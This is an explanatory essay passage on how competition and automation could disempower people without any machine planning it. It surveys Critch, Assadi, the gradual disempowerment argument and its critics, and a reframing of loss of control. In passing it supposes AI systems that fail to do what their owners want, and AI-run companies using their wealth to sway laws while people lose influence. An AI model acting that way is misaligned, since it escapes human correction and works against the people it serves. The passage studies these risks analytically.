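In 2021 the researcher Andrew Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that lead to much the same result whoever carries out the parts. In one of his stories, companies automate their management because automated rivals are faster. The companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. If one company's board tried to stop this, it would only lose its customers to another company. Critch wanted people who worry about AI to look for such processes, as well as for particular machines that might cause a disaster.

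A process of this kind continues when its parts are replaced, which is one of the features Pettit requires of an agent. Footbinding also had this feature, but it had no goal of its own. If the process has nothing that represents its results, it is mindless in all three senses. That may make it harder to stop, because there is no one to persuade and no single office to close.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses what might restrain competition on a larger scale. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had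 more diseases, so most people would probably not have chosen the change.

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. On the lake, an authority could order everyone to use a filter, or the owners could sign an agreement and inspect one another's farms. A defensive advantage would be like a wall around each farm that kept out the others' waste, so an owner could keep his water clean whatever his neighbours did.

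If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who put these at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 would have to accept a probability of at least 21 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, but argues that one needs to be very confident about at least one of the three restraints to dismiss the possibility. Even without these restraints, competition might be too weak to determine the future. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although this seems to put them at a disadvantage. He suspects that people can afford such choices because they are unusually rich now, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the losers.

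An evolutionary future need not be bad by Assadi's definition. He also mentions Bostrom's extreme case, in which digital minds replace people and lose the ability to feel anything because experience doesn't help them compete. Such a world could be full of intelligent activity but mindless in the sense of having no experience.

### Why people make poor switches

A switch in the Ural computer could have broken, but it couldn't have got bored and left, as the student in the stadium did. The parts of an optimiser made of people can refuse an order, resign, talk to a journalist or decide not to take a rule literally.

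Some of these powers depend on understanding. A clerk can't leak a plan she doesn't know about, and if she refuses forms at random, she is as likely to stop something good as something bad. The officials who questioned Robodebt could do so because they knew how the scheme calculated debts. An organisation that wanted obedient staff would therefore have a reason to keep them ignorant.

Leaving requires much less understanding. The student had no idea that she was part of a translating machine, but she still spoiled its last word. Even people who know nothing about a system will stop working for it if they are too hungry, tired or frightened, so the system depends on meeting at least some of their needs. This gives members some protection but doesn't protect outsiders. A well-paid clerk may keep stamping forms that ruin people in another town.

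Staff also reinterpret their instructions, often to make the system work better. They normally use their own judgement to fill gaps in the rules. When they stop doing so in a work-to-rule protest, and do only what the rule book requires, a railway or a post office can slow almost to a halt. The same discretion lets officials help somebody whose case the rules didn't foresee or, if they are prejudiced, obstruct them.

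Organisations can limit all these powers by replacing people who object. A rule can stay in place even if a hundred people resign over it, as long as there is always another applicant who needs the work. The powers matter most when many people use them together or when the people using them have scarce skills.

### Replacing the people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on people does much to keep large institutions useful to them. People influence the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for an industry they dislike. They also influence it without trying to, because it needs their labour and sells mostly to them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and for over a century about 60 per cent has gone to pay for labour. Someone who wants coffee can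 usually buy it, because farmers, shippers and baristas want an income and the customer has earned one too.

On this account, an economy can serve people without having that goal. Even brutal regimes have needed farmers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues think those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems did nearly all the work, regimes could neglect those needs without collapsing. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to faster rivals. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence its laws and culture. People might remain comfortable for a time while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

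All of this can happen without any machine planning it. Each manager only has to find that a machine is cheaper than an employee, much as each owner on the lake finds that he makes more money by switching off his filter.

Critics doubt that this is a separate danger. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. If the machines reliably obeyed their owners, somebody would still be in charge. Competition might leave those owners little choice, as it did the owners of the two cloth mills, but they could agree on a limit much more easily than millions of people without work could.

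In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that when he described how people would lose economic power, his critics said the state would redistribute wealth. When he explained why the state might stop listening to citizens, they said culture and democratic institutions would hold it to account. His complaint is fair if each institution depends on the others to restrain it. But it doesn't show that all of them would fail together, since a constitution or a habit of voting may last long after the conditions that produced it.

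*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI will keep improving unhindered while people lose their influence, because society can slow technology down. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can vote, and they can strike while employers still need them, so resistance would be strongest early on. It is hard to say whether that would be early enough, because people may not notice what they are losing. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit and colleagues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and knows of no good solution.

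The tie to human interests might also weaken before people lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If a loan officer approves whatever her assistant recommends, the bank still employs a person but no longer gets her judgement. If such teams are cheaper than people working alone, they could take over much of the economy even when their decisions reflect human values less well. The number of people employed would then be a poor measure of people's influence.

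Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to pursue the goal. People can lose control by becoming unable to choose or change their goals, even if no machine gains control. Chin and colleagues think groups have long been able to lose control in this way. In the clerks' office, for example, everyone with the authority to change the card on the wall might retire without naming a successor. The clerks would keep making paperclips, and a new clerk who asked why would learn only that the instruction was on the card.
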